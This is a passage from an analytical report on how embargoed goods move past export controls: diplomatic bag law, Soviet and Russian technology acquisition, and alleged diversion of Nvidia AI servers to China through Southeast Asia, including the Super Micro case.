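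The Convention forbids diplomats to put missile parts in a diplomatic bag, but it also forbids customs officers to open the bag to look for them. Nelson shows from the records of the negotiations that the drafters put these two duties in separate paragraphs so that the bag's protection would not depend on its contents.

A courier who accompanies the diplomatic bag carries an official document stating his status and the number of packages, and officers may not arrest or detain him. A courier appointed for a single trip loses this protection after delivering the bag. An airline captain may also carry a bag but does not count as a courier. Countries that the bag passes through must protect it as fully as the destination does, so customs officers at a transshipment hub have no more power over it than those at the destination.

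Other consignments connected with an embassy or consulate get less protection.

| Consignment | Can officers look inside? |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic bag | No, even if they suspect misuse |
| Consular bag, sent between a government and its consulates | Only if the sending state agrees. If officers have serious reason to suspect the bag and that state refuses, the bag goes back |
| A diplomat's personal baggage (Article 36) | Yes, if they have serious grounds to think it contains prohibited goods or goods that are not for personal or official use. The diplomat or a representative must be present |
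| Ordinary freight addressed to an embassy | Probably. Article 36 frees goods for official use from customs duties but does not exempt them from inspection |

A separate 1963 convention covers consular bags. It does not let officers find out what is in a bag against the sender's wishes, but it lets them keep the bag out of the country, which would often be enough for an export control.

Governments once followed a similar custom for diplomatic bags. The law professor Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* that a state that suspected a bag could challenge the courier. The sending state could then take the bag back unopened or let both sides inspect it. At the 1961 conference, Britain took up a proposal to let a receiving state with serious suspicions require the sender to withdraw a bag. The proposal lost by 37 votes to 22, and a similar one from Ghana lost by 43 to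 8. The Soviet delegate, G. I. Tunkin, had argued that governments could use such a power to block genuine communications for invented reasons.

Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia tried to keep the old custom by joining the Convention on condition that they could ask to have a suspect bag opened in front of a diplomat, and send it back if the sending country refused. Bahrain and Qatar claimed a right to open some bags themselves. Australia rejected all five countries' conditions as invalid, and several other governments rejected some of them.

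The Convention does not set a maximum size or weight for diplomatic bags, and they can travel without a courier. *Fourth report on the status of the diplomatic courier* (Yankov, 1983) has separate sections on bags entrusted to the master of a merchant ship, sent by post, and sent by ordinary land, air or sea transport. In principle, a government could send a very large object this way.

### The Soviet truck and the Dikko crate

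In July 1984 a white Mercedes truck arrived at the Swiss border in Basel. The three Soviets inside said officers did not need to inspect it because the whole vehicle was a diplomatic bag, according to Time's *Diplomacy*. The Swiss objected to its size. They said that although the Convention sets no limit, in practice a bag almost never includes cartons over 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms).

The Swiss sealed the truck and let it drive on to the Soviet mission in Geneva. There the Soviets refused to reveal the contents, the Swiss refused to remove the seals, and the truck headed back to the Soviet Union. West German officials stopped it at the East German border. According to Nelson, they objected less to its size than to the idea that a self-propelled vehicle could be a diplomatic bag.

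The Soviets then agreed to an inspection at their embassy in Bonn. A West German government spokesman told reporters that officials there saw 207 containers but did not open any. The Soviets said the cargo was radio, electrical and other routine equipment, but nobody independent checked this. The Christian Science Monitor's *9 tons of 'diplomatic baggage' escorted back to East bloc* (1984) reports that police escorted the truck to the border after a ten-day standoff.

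Nelson adds that the Soviets had the crates stamped as individual bags at the embassy, which dealt with both objections without removing anything from the load. Sources differ on whether nine tonnes was the weight of the cargo or the truck, but even if it was all cargo, the containers averaged only about 43 kilograms each. The Convention does not limit the number of packages in a bag either, so the informal Swiss limit on each carton would not have limited the total.

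The size of the load still mattered. A few sacks would probably have gone through Basel without comment, but the truck drove more than 4,000 miles and went home without Swiss permission to unload. The newspaper report is good evidence that the containers stayed shut, because it was published at the time and cites a named official. Nelson's details are secondhand, from a 1987 book on diplomatic crime. None of the sources shows that the truck carried anything illicit.

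British customs officers handled another supposed bag differently in the same year. Umaru Dikko had been a minister in Nigeria until a coup in December 1983, when he fled to London. Kidnappers took him from his home, drugged him and put him in a crate, which they sent to Stansted Airport as extra cargo for a flight to Nigeria. They claimed the crate was a diplomatic bag.

Officers noticed a medicinal smell. The crate had no official seal or diplomatic markings, and the attaché with it could not produce credentials proving that it was a diplomatic bag. They opened it and found Dikko alive. The smell gave them a reason to look inside, but they had the right to do so only because the marks and papers were missing. Nelson thinks that opening a properly marked crate would have violated the Convention even with a man inside, a harsh conclusion that follows from the Convention's wording.

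### Whether officers may X-ray a bag or use dogs

Officers might learn something about a bag without opening it, by using an X-ray machine or a drug-sniffing dog. Lawyers disagree about whether this is legal. The legal adviser to the British Foreign Office thought it was, because Article 27 forbids only opening and detaining the bag. Others call scanning a "constructive opening", which they consider forbidden because it has the same effect as opening the bag.

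The Convention's text supports both sides. It makes embassy buildings "immune from search" and a diplomat's baggage "exempt from inspection" except where there are serious suspicions. The drafters used neither phrase for the bag, which favours the British view. But Article 40 requires transit countries to give a bag "the same inviolability and protection" as the receiving state must give it. That wording would be odd if the receiving state did not owe the bag inviolability.

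People who favour scanning also argue that the privilege exists to help embassies do their work, so a bag full of contraband is not entitled to protection. Nelson replies that officers would have to scan many lawful bags to find the ones containing contraband. Her reply seems consistent with what the drafters intended, since they refused to make protection depend on a bag's contents. She still wanted governments to reconsider the rule because she thought the abuses were serious.

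In 1976 the General Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a UN body that prepares draft treaties, to work on more detailed rules for couriers and bags. The Commission spent more than a decade on the question. Some members thought electronic scanning would be the best compromise between secrecy and security. A Sudanese member replied that scanning was a form of inspection and needed the sender's consent. Members from Spain and Argentina feared that machines would soon be able to read the documents inside. A member from Zaire pointed out that poorer countries could not afford the equipment, so they could not respond in kind when richer countries scanned their bags.

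In 1986 the Commission could not agree on whether to ban electronic examination of diplomatic bags, so it sent governments a draft with the ban in square brackets to mark the disagreement. In 1987 an authoritative American summary of foreign relations law stated that officers with serious suspicions could have a diplomatic bag opened or returned. Nelson traced this statement to the Commission's draft and noted that the Convention contains no such rule.

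In 1987 a UN conference on drug trafficking warned the International Law Commission that smugglers could use diplomatic bags to carry drugs, according to the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier*. At the Commission's *2078th meeting* (1988), one member summed up the problem as a choice between making the bag's protection absolute, allowing electronic inspection, and treating the bag like a consular one. In 1989 the Commission adopted 32 articles and two optional protocols, published as its *Draft articles on the status of the diplomatic courier*, and recommended an international conference to take them further. The draft has not become a binding treaty. In 2009 Denza still stated the law as the 1961 rule that a state may not open or detain a diplomatic bag even if it suspects abuse.

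Scanning would also have limited effect, because officers could not open or hold a bag even if an X-ray showed a rifle inside. Their government could protest, expel a diplomat or watch whoever collected the bag, but the rifle would still reach the embassy. Many dual-use items would not look suspicious, since an embassy might well need a computer or a pump. A radiation detector is easier to defend legally than an X-ray machine because it sends nothing into the bag, but officers still could not open or hold the bag after an alarm.

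### Why governments hold back

In practice, the fear of retaliation has mattered more than the legal dispute. Article 47 lets a state apply the Convention's rules restrictively to another state's mission if that state has treated its own mission the same way. Nearly every government both sends and receives diplomats, and Denza describes the diplomats a government sends as, in a sense, hostages to how it treats the ones it receives.

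Britain had a strong reason to search Libyan bags in April 1984, after someone fired from the Libyan mission in London into a crowd of demonstrators and killed a policewoman. When the staff left the building ten days later, the authorities questioned them and searched them electronically, but did not search or scan their bags. British intelligence officials believed that the murder weapon left the country in one of them, but this remains unproven.

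The Foreign Office's legal adviser called the decision political. Libya had reserved the right to have suspect bags opened, so British bags in Tripoli were an easy target for retaliation. A few months later, Kuwait began scanning diplomatic bags after a series of bombings. Britain led the international protest, although its own lawyers considered scanning legal.

The United States had even more to lose, as the world's largest sender of diplomatic bags. Between April and December 1987 the State Department received 52,914 bags from its missions and sent out 42,446, almost 350 a day in total. When Congressman Stephen Solarz proposed a bill to prevent the misuse of bags, the department opposed it, because other countries could apply any new restriction to American bags. It also worried that scanning would reveal secrets about its communications equipment.

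This makes the rule hard to change. Countries that send the most diplomatic bags suffer most from retaliation. They include the United States, which also has some of the most extensive export controls. A government that has few embassies and uses its bags for smuggling is less exposed to retaliation.

### What embassies did for the trade in controlled goods

Most of the evidence about controlled goods concerns Iraq and comes from the Iraq Survey Group. A former Iraqi diplomat told the group that embassy staff had smuggled prohibited equipment on weekly charter flights from Moscow through Damascus to Baghdad, from 2001 until the American-led invasion of 2003. He said the equipment included radar and satellite-navigation jammers, night-vision equipment and small missile components.

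This is one man's account, though a detailed one, and captured contracts confirm that Iraq was buying military goods from Russian companies. The Russian government denied supplying weapons. It is less clear that diplomatic immunity protected the flights. The group does not mention bags on board, and notes only that some flights went uninspected even though they had been reported to the UN. The same diplomat described bribes to Russian customs officials, which would probably have been unnecessary if the officials had not been allowed to inspect the goods.

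The group's evidence for courier runs is weaker. It writes that Iraq "reportedly" moved cash and equipment on "bimonthly" diplomatic courier runs to Moscow, but gives no source or quantities. "Bimonthly" can mean every two months or twice a month, so there may have been six runs a year or 24.

During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina reportedly used a diplomatic bag to send several limpet mines, which attach to a ship's hull, to its embassy in Spain. Agents planned to use them to blow up a British warship at Gibraltar, but the Spanish police stopped the plot before they could place the mines. The account comes from later retellings rather than an official finding, so it is only moderate evidence of how the mines travelled. If the account is true, the bag got the mines into Spain, and the plot failed after that.

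A drug case in Nelson's article is better documented. In May 1985 an official from the Belgian embassy in New Delhi flew to New York with 22 pounds of heroin, worth more than $40 million, in a diplomatic bag. He handed it to an undercover American drug enforcement agent at a hotel, and officers arrested him when he came back for his fee. He claimed immunity but had none in the United States, because he was not accredited there. As with the uranium sellers in Georgia, undercover work caught a smuggler whom a border check would have missed.

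Later finds were on a similar scale. Italian authorities found 40 kilograms of cocaine in an Ecuadorian diplomatic bag in 2012, and Indian customs found 30 kilograms of gold in a diplomatic consignment from the United Arab Emirates in 2020. These cases show that smugglers have used diplomatic protection to move small, valuable loads, but nobody knows how often they succeeded because the bags that went through unopened can't be counted.

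The strongest evidence of embassies' role in trading controlled goods concerns office work rather than transport. By mid-2001, Iraq had signed military contracts worth $10 million with North Korean companies. According to the Iraq Survey Group, North Korea's embassy in Damascus arranged many of the transactions and assigned the shipments to an Iraqi agent in Syria, who would send them on. The embassy received payment for part of one contract through a Syrian company, and its economic section handled secure messages. The Iraqis asked that all communications go through their own embassy in Damascus.

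Many of these findings come from captured documents, which makes them more reliable than a former official's memory. The documents are better evidence of what the two governments planned than of what arrived, and North Korea eventually backed away from some of the contracts. Under the plans, the goods were to travel on North Korean ships to Syrian ports, or occasionally by aircraft, while the embassies handled orders, money and messages.

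Iraq followed the same pattern when it bought missile engines from Polish scrapyards. A former senior official said that staff from the Iraqi embassy in Warsaw had helped arrange the shipments. The engines themselves went as freight. One consignment in 2002, containing 32 engines and 750 related items, arrived at the Syrian port of Tartus. Pakistan had also used its embassies for its first centrifuge orders.

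On this evidence, carrying goods under diplomatic protection gave weapons programmes a minor advantage, useful for cash and small components. They gained more from officials abroad who could buy on their behalf. Promoting trade is a normal embassy function under Article 3 of the Convention, so a diplomat who meets manufacturers does not look suspicious. If the host country discovers the buying, it can expel him, but it cannot arrest or prosecute him unless his government waives his immunity.

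The Convention also forbids the host country to enter the embassy without permission and protects the embassy's records wherever they are, which makes a transfer harder to discover later. The Iraq Survey Group could read so much of Iraq's correspondence because the government that wrote it had fallen. In an ordinary investigation, the authorities have to rely on the manufacturers, banks and freight companies the embassy deals with, which have no diplomatic immunity and whose records can reveal much of the same transaction.

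No confirmed case of AI chips being carried in a diplomatic bag has been published. The law would not prevent it, since a server the size of a large suitcase could travel as a marked package, but a big computing cluster would need many packages. Buyers would also have little reason to take the risk while ordinary freight works, as it allegedly did for Greg Lui's 27 servers.

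## Did embargoes keep computers and chips from the Soviet Union and Russia?

Western governments tried to keep computing hardware from the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and have tried to keep it from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Computers and chips got through both embargoes. How much they helped the buyer depended on how many arrived and whether its engineers could copy them.

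### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to coordinate their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods, including computers. In 1985 the members were Japan and 14 NATO countries. They worked by informal consensus, and critics complained that some members enforced the rules weakly or inconsistently. CoCom closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later.

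Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and South Africa did not belong to CoCom, so a trader could divert a computer through one of them. Traders could also use front companies inside a member state.

### The VAX computers

Richard Mueller, a West German trader, allegedly did both. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), an assessment by the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, says he once had more than 75 firms in six countries. In 1981 the United States put him on a list of customers forbidden to buy high technology. According to TIME, a firm he controlled still bought two VAX minicomputers over the next two years from the West German subsidiary of their American manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. The machines went missing, and American officials could not prove where they had gone.

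In late 1983 Mueller allegedly tried to send seven more VAX computers to the Soviet Union, with related hardware and software. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought the equipment in the United States. According to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983), the manufacturer apparently delivered the equipment to South Africa, and it then travelled to northern Europe.

American officials warned West Germany one day before the *Elgaren*, a Swedish container ship, was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. When the ship docked, a judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, and three appeal judges had to overrule the decision with little time left, according to TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. Officers detained the equipment on 9 November, according to *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (Regan, 1983), in which the US Treasury Secretary thanked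 the West German finance minister.

Swedish police and customs officers then watched four crates in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend. They held the cargo on Monday, 21 November, an hour before it was due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). A tip rather than a routine inspection led officers to stop the cargo, as with the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*.

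Sources disagree about how much the authorities seized. CIA director William Casey's article *Technology for Peace* (1984) mentions several VAX computers and 30 tons of related equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Technology transfer and our allies* gives nearly 50 tons. Casey added that "much larger quantities" of computing and electronic equipment had already reached the Soviet Union through Mueller's firms and others. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Mueller's deliveries between 1978 and 1983 were worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

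According to the 1985 assessment, the Soviet Union wanted a VAX because engineers could use it to design chips. Early press reports described the cargo in Sweden as a complete missile guidance system, but chip design seems a more plausible use for a general-purpose computer, and it fits the Soviet Union's other purchases better.

The seizures did not end the trade. In December 1988 American customs announced the arrest of a man in Miami who had allegedly tried to ship a VAX 8800, worth $1.1 million, to Bulgaria (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)).

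### The Farewell documents

Western governments learned far more about Soviet purchasing from an informant than from seizures. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named Farewell, photographed 4,000 KGB documents about the collection of Western technology and gave them to French intelligence. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. Until then, only a few American officials had suspected the programme, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996). The KGB had set up a special directorate for this work in 1970 (Oleson, 2024), so the documents exposed about a decade of activity.

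The 1985 assessment doesn't name Vetrov, but it reports figures that only Soviet officials would have had, such as the budget for individual requests and the research costs ministries believed they had saved. The Farewell documents were probably a major source for the assessment.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet Union had one programme for obtaining samples and another for buying in volume. Under the sample programme, weapons designers asked for particular items and documents, and a government commission assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. These collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 technical documents between 1976 and 1980.

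In the early 1980s Western technology helped about 5,000 Soviet military projects a year. It eliminated or significantly shortened research stages in 27 per cent of them and raised the technical level in another 66 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The ministries' estimates of their savings are less reliable because Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to look more successful, although the assessment described the estimates as conservative.

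### What the Soviet Union gained

A single computer that got through the embargo could be very useful to Soviet engineers because they could copy its design. They modelled their Ryad computers on the IBM 370. They also copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept most of the part number to avoid confusion.

But the Soviets still needed factories to make the copies, so they bought more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s. In one year they illegally acquired 99 diffusion furnaces, which treat silicon wafers at high temperature, and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals. The Office of the Secretary of Defense identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversion of all kinds.

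Traders may also have shipped as many as 100 million finished chips a year to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. That is a large number for a smuggling operation, but only about one chip for every four inhabitants. A large computer of the period could contain thousands of chips, so these shipments could have supplied many weapons projects but probably could not have equipped a whole economy with computers.

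The assessment gives no total for complete computers. Each case described here involved one machine or a small batch, which would have been useful mostly as designs to copy or as tools for engineers. The Soviet Union's larger gain was the ability to make more of its own chips.

In the 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that worked with electronic controllers from Kongsberg, a Norwegian company. The Soviets used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, and the sales broke its rules. The case led to the prosecution of two senior executives and damaged relations between Japan and the United States.

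A few machine tools can make propellers for many submarines, so a small number of illegal sales could have a large effect. It is harder to say how much quieter these particular tools made the Soviet fleet. The 1985 assessment shows that Soviet intelligence had also obtained Western acoustic equipment for the same purpose, so the propellers may account for only part of the improvement.

### Why Soviet computing remained behind

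The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Soviet Union was 10 to 12 years behind the West in microelectronics in the mid-1970s, and four to six years behind by 1985. CIA director Casey gave similar figures in 1984. Both wanted stricter export controls, so they had a reason to emphasise Soviet progress. Their figures measure how advanced the technology was, not how many computers each side had.

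The Soviet lag shrank despite CoCom, but not entirely through smuggling. Casey wrote that the Soviets had bought about $50 billion of Western equipment and machinery since 1970, some of it openly. Before 1980 they could also legally buy hundreds of tons of the silicon used to make chips.

The remaining lag does not prove that the embargo worked either. The assessment attributed it to the Soviet system's weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Soviet researchers were good at basic science but had trouble turning advanced devices into products that factories could mass-produce. The assessment predicted that the Soviet Union would remain dependent on Western innovation even if it made major economic reforms.

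Copying also kept Soviet engineers behind, because they could begin only after a Western company had made the original. In 1985 the American government expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, since engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and also master the manufacturing steps. It predicted that the overall gap in microelectronics would widen again.

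Some evidence suggests that the controls themselves had an effect. Soviet collectors fully or partly met only about a third of the sample programme's requests each year. The assessment attributes this partly to export controls, along with industrial security and counterintelligence. But requests grew by about 15 per cent a year, which suggests that the designers still found them worthwhile.

The embargo probably made it harder for the Soviet Union to catch up, but these figures cannot separate its effect from the Soviet Union's own economic problems.

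### Russia's imports since 2022

In 2022, a group of governments including the United States, Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union made their restrictions on exports to Russia much more severe. They later agreed on a list of "common high-priority items", the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons production. The list includes chips as well as bearings, navigation equipment and machine tools.

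*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026), the newest study of the trade, finds that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period. Chinese deliveries rose sharply in 2023, but total imports have not returned to their pre-war level, even though Russia has needed more of the goods to expand its weapons production. China supplied 25 to 30 per cent of these goods before the war and now supplies around 75 to 85 per cent.

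The true fall may be smaller. Russia has stopped publishing detailed trade data, so Risinger and Hilgenstock add up what other countries say they export to Russia. They believe this covers 97 to 98 per cent of its imports, although the United Arab Emirates is missing and Hong Kong's data are incomplete. The Ukrainian KSE Institute (2026), which produces the tracker, acknowledged in the first edition that such data almost certainly undercount the trade. Governments under Western pressure have a reason to hide their exports, and goods declared for another country may not appear as Russian imports.

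Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, seem to reach a less favourable conclusion. They find that countries outside the sanctions have fully replaced the lost supplies for two-thirds of strategic products. But this measure counts a minor component the same as an expensive machine, so Russia could have found new suppliers for most products while spending much less in total.

Western chips have continued to reach Russia through other countries. China largely replaced Western suppliers of some electronic components, but not of processors and certain other chips. Hong Kong took over much of the trade in those. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that companies in the sanctioning countries still make many of these chips, and earlier data support this. American and European companies such as Intel and Infineon made most of the chips that Russia imported in the first nine months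 of 2023, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Rustavi 2. The data did not show who exported them, and Bloomberg found no indication that the manufacturers had broken the law. Most restricted technology came through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Russia's partners in its customs union, such as Kazakhstan, do not seem to have been a major route for most of these goods. Network equipment is an exception, as Western exports of it to these countries rose after the invasion. Research on European trade also suggests that some goods sent across Russia to neighbouring countries never arrived.

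### What Russia pays

The restrictions have also made many of these goods more expensive. *From sanctions to price surges*, a study by Bank of Finland researchers, found that China's prices for controlled goods sent to Russia rose by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sent elsewhere, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* adds results for Turkey and a group of 14 supplier countries.

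| What the figure compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Price of Chinese controlled goods for Russia, 2021 to 2024 | Up 87% |
| Average price of controlled goods from 14 countries, 2021 to 2024 | Up 75% |
| Price rises for sanctioned goods from Turkey, relative to its other exports | 25–55% |
| What Russia paid China for high-priority goods in 2025, relative to China's other customers | About 300% more |
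| What Russia paid all suppliers for high-priority goods, relative to the world price | Less than 50% more for most of the war |

The last two results come from Risinger and Hilgenstock. A premium of 300 per cent means Russia pays four times as much as China's other customers. The Bank of Finland's figure of 87 per cent is the price increase since 2021, when Russia was already paying China more than others did. Fortune's *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (2025) says in its headline that other countries charged Russia only 9 per cent extra. This seems to be a misreading, since the 9 per cent refers to goods not going to Russia.

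Higher prices can hide a fall in quantity. The value of Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 per cent between 2021 and 2024, but their volume fell by 13 per cent, so the average price roughly doubled. If a country spends half as much as before and pays 50 per cent more for each item, it gets only a third as many.

These estimates are uncertain. A higher average price might mean that Russia is buying better versions of a product, and Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they combine different goods. They do not claim that the controls caused the premium. The Bank of Finland's researchers are more confident and conclude that sanctions have effectively limited Russia's access. Russia's prices rose much faster than those paid by other customers, which supports this conclusion because worldwide inflation cannot explain the difference.

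### Cheap chips and AI servers

Higher prices and smaller volumes have not kept Western chips out of Russian weapons. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, including Kh-101 cruise missiles, and that 72 per cent of the components were of American origin. The count is clear evidence that Russia obtained the parts, but it does not show how many Russia could buy after 2022, since some may have come from older stocks.

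Many of these components are cheap commodity chips, such as the microcontrollers in cars and household appliances. Companies sell nearly a trillion chips worldwide each year, and only a small share are AI processors. A weapons manufacturer can probably afford four times the usual price for a chip that costs a few dollars, and it can buy from many distributors.

An AI server is much more like a VAX than like a microcontroller. The 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly ordered cost about $280,000 each, and the few companies that sell such machines can ask detailed questions about the buyer. A premium of 300 per cent would add $840,000 to the price of each server. A large computing cluster also needs many servers. Russia's success in buying microcontrollers is therefore weak evidence that China could obtain enough AI servers in the same way.

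Buyers of diverted servers may also get no help from the manufacturer. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. In the Soviet case, the traders sometimes installed, tested and serviced the equipment themselves. They charged high prices for their work, though the Office of the Secretary of Defense did not consider them outrageous.

The Soviet Union and Russia both obtained a wide range of embargoed items. The evidence that controls limited how much got through and raised prices is much better for Russia, because trade data show both effects. The Soviet Union bought thousands of pieces of chip-making equipment despite CoCom, but it could not make computers as advanced as those in the West.

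## How have controlled AI chips reached China, and how were the transfers discovered?

In the largest known cases, exporters described the chips correctly and shipped them from the United States to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which American law allowed without a licence. Someone then allegedly sent them on to China. Whether a shipment broke the law depends on its date, because the rules have changed almost every year since 2022.

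### The American chip rules

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then openly designed weaker models for Chinese customers that fell below the limits. In an earlier case, it was the buyer, Iran, that had sought to stay under the limits, by ordering valves just below those for nuclear equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip rules a year later. According to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*, one purpose was to cover chips designed to fall just below the limits.

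| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover Middle Eastern countries and companies abroad with headquarters in China |
| January 2025 | A licence requirement for the whole world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | A restriction on the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker models for China, which the administration later reversed |
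| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of applications to send the more powerful H200 to China |
| November 2026 | A licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

President Trump had announced the H200 policy late in 2025, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the new review policy a formal rule. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data reported by HeadTopics. These chips may not all have been delivered, but Chinese companies now had a lawful source for at least one of the models in the smuggling cases.

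The November rule took effect on the 19th, four days after the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Chips for the five countries need no licence if the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company and the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the bureau's reason for choosing these countries, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies.

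All the shipments described below took place before this rule.

### A legal sale, then a second shipment

On the usual route, a manufacturer or dealer sells to a company in a country for which exporters need no licence, and that company or a freight firm sends the goods on to Hong Kong or mainland China. Lui's 27 servers allegedly went this way. American law requires a licence for the second shipment, as it does for a direct export to China. An exporter who knows from the start that the servers will go to China also breaks the law with the first shipment, even if the papers accurately describe the goods and the immediate recipient.

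C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, a little less than one server in the Lui case, so these look more like sales by small dealers than large, organised purchases. C4ADS counted only chips that the trade data mentioned explicitly, so the total leaves out any shipments that dealers described more vaguely.

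Southeast Asian countries have imported far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of these chips may have been diverted to China, but Chinese companies could also rent computing time in foreign data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing. Many companies concluded that renting was legal, and demand for chips moved from China to its neighbours.

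BIS now says that the 2023 rule always covered some of this renting, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. The November rule explicitly requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit is roughly the maximum output of 750 H100s. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that takes on such customers later may need a licence for chips it already has.

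A Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre abroad gets the computing power without a covert transfer, but it has less control because the exporting government can cut off or inspect the data centre. Import figures alone cannot show which chips stayed in Southeast Asia and which went on to China.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers that Super Micro, a Californian company, builds around Nvidia's chips. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the three defendants in the indictment, which became public on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was the contractor who helped stage dummy servers. Prosecutors did not charge the company itself.

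The scheme allegedly began around October 2023. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The indictment does not name the buyer. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand.

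Prosecutors specifically allege only that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, over about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion worth of servers the intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025, though press reports often describe the full amount as diverted. Most of the remainder may well have gone to China too, since shipments at the rate alleged for those three weeks would have used up the full $2.5 billion in 15 weeks.

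Super Micro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department each came to look for the servers and allegedly saw replicas. When the compliance staff planned an inspection, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies, eWeek reports. Sun set up a similar display for the Commerce Department in December 2025. A surveillance camera had filmed workers using hair dryers to remove the labels from real servers and putting them on the dummies, according to a Reuters report by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. An inspector who checked the serial numbers on those labels against a list would have found that they matched.

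The charges still came only three months after the December visit. Investigators may already have had other evidence against the group, in which case the display did little to help the smugglers.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is much better evidence of a conspiracy to send these servers to China than an indictment is, but it does not establish that Liaw took part. The full value of the diverted servers also remains an allegation.

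### The Californian dealers and Operation Gatekeeper

Greg Lui's alleged shipments followed the same route on a smaller scale. Prosecutors say that his company, Earthmade, received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia, where Lui claimed to have customers, the Los Angeles Times reports. The alleged payments may have looked suspicious to anyone who examined them, because an exporter normally pays a shipping company to move its goods rather than being paid by one.

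In 2025, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, the owners of ALX Solutions, with illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. They alleged that the company's money came from Hong Kong and China rather than from the companies it shipped to.

According to the Los Angeles Times, prosecutors allege that Lui's buyer was the Chinese government. Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling goods out of the country and conspiring to launder money. These charges, like those against the owners of ALX, have not been proven.

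Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, is unusual because the authorities seized some of the hardware. The chips and cash they seized were worth $50 million in total, less than a tenth of the value of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in three weeks.

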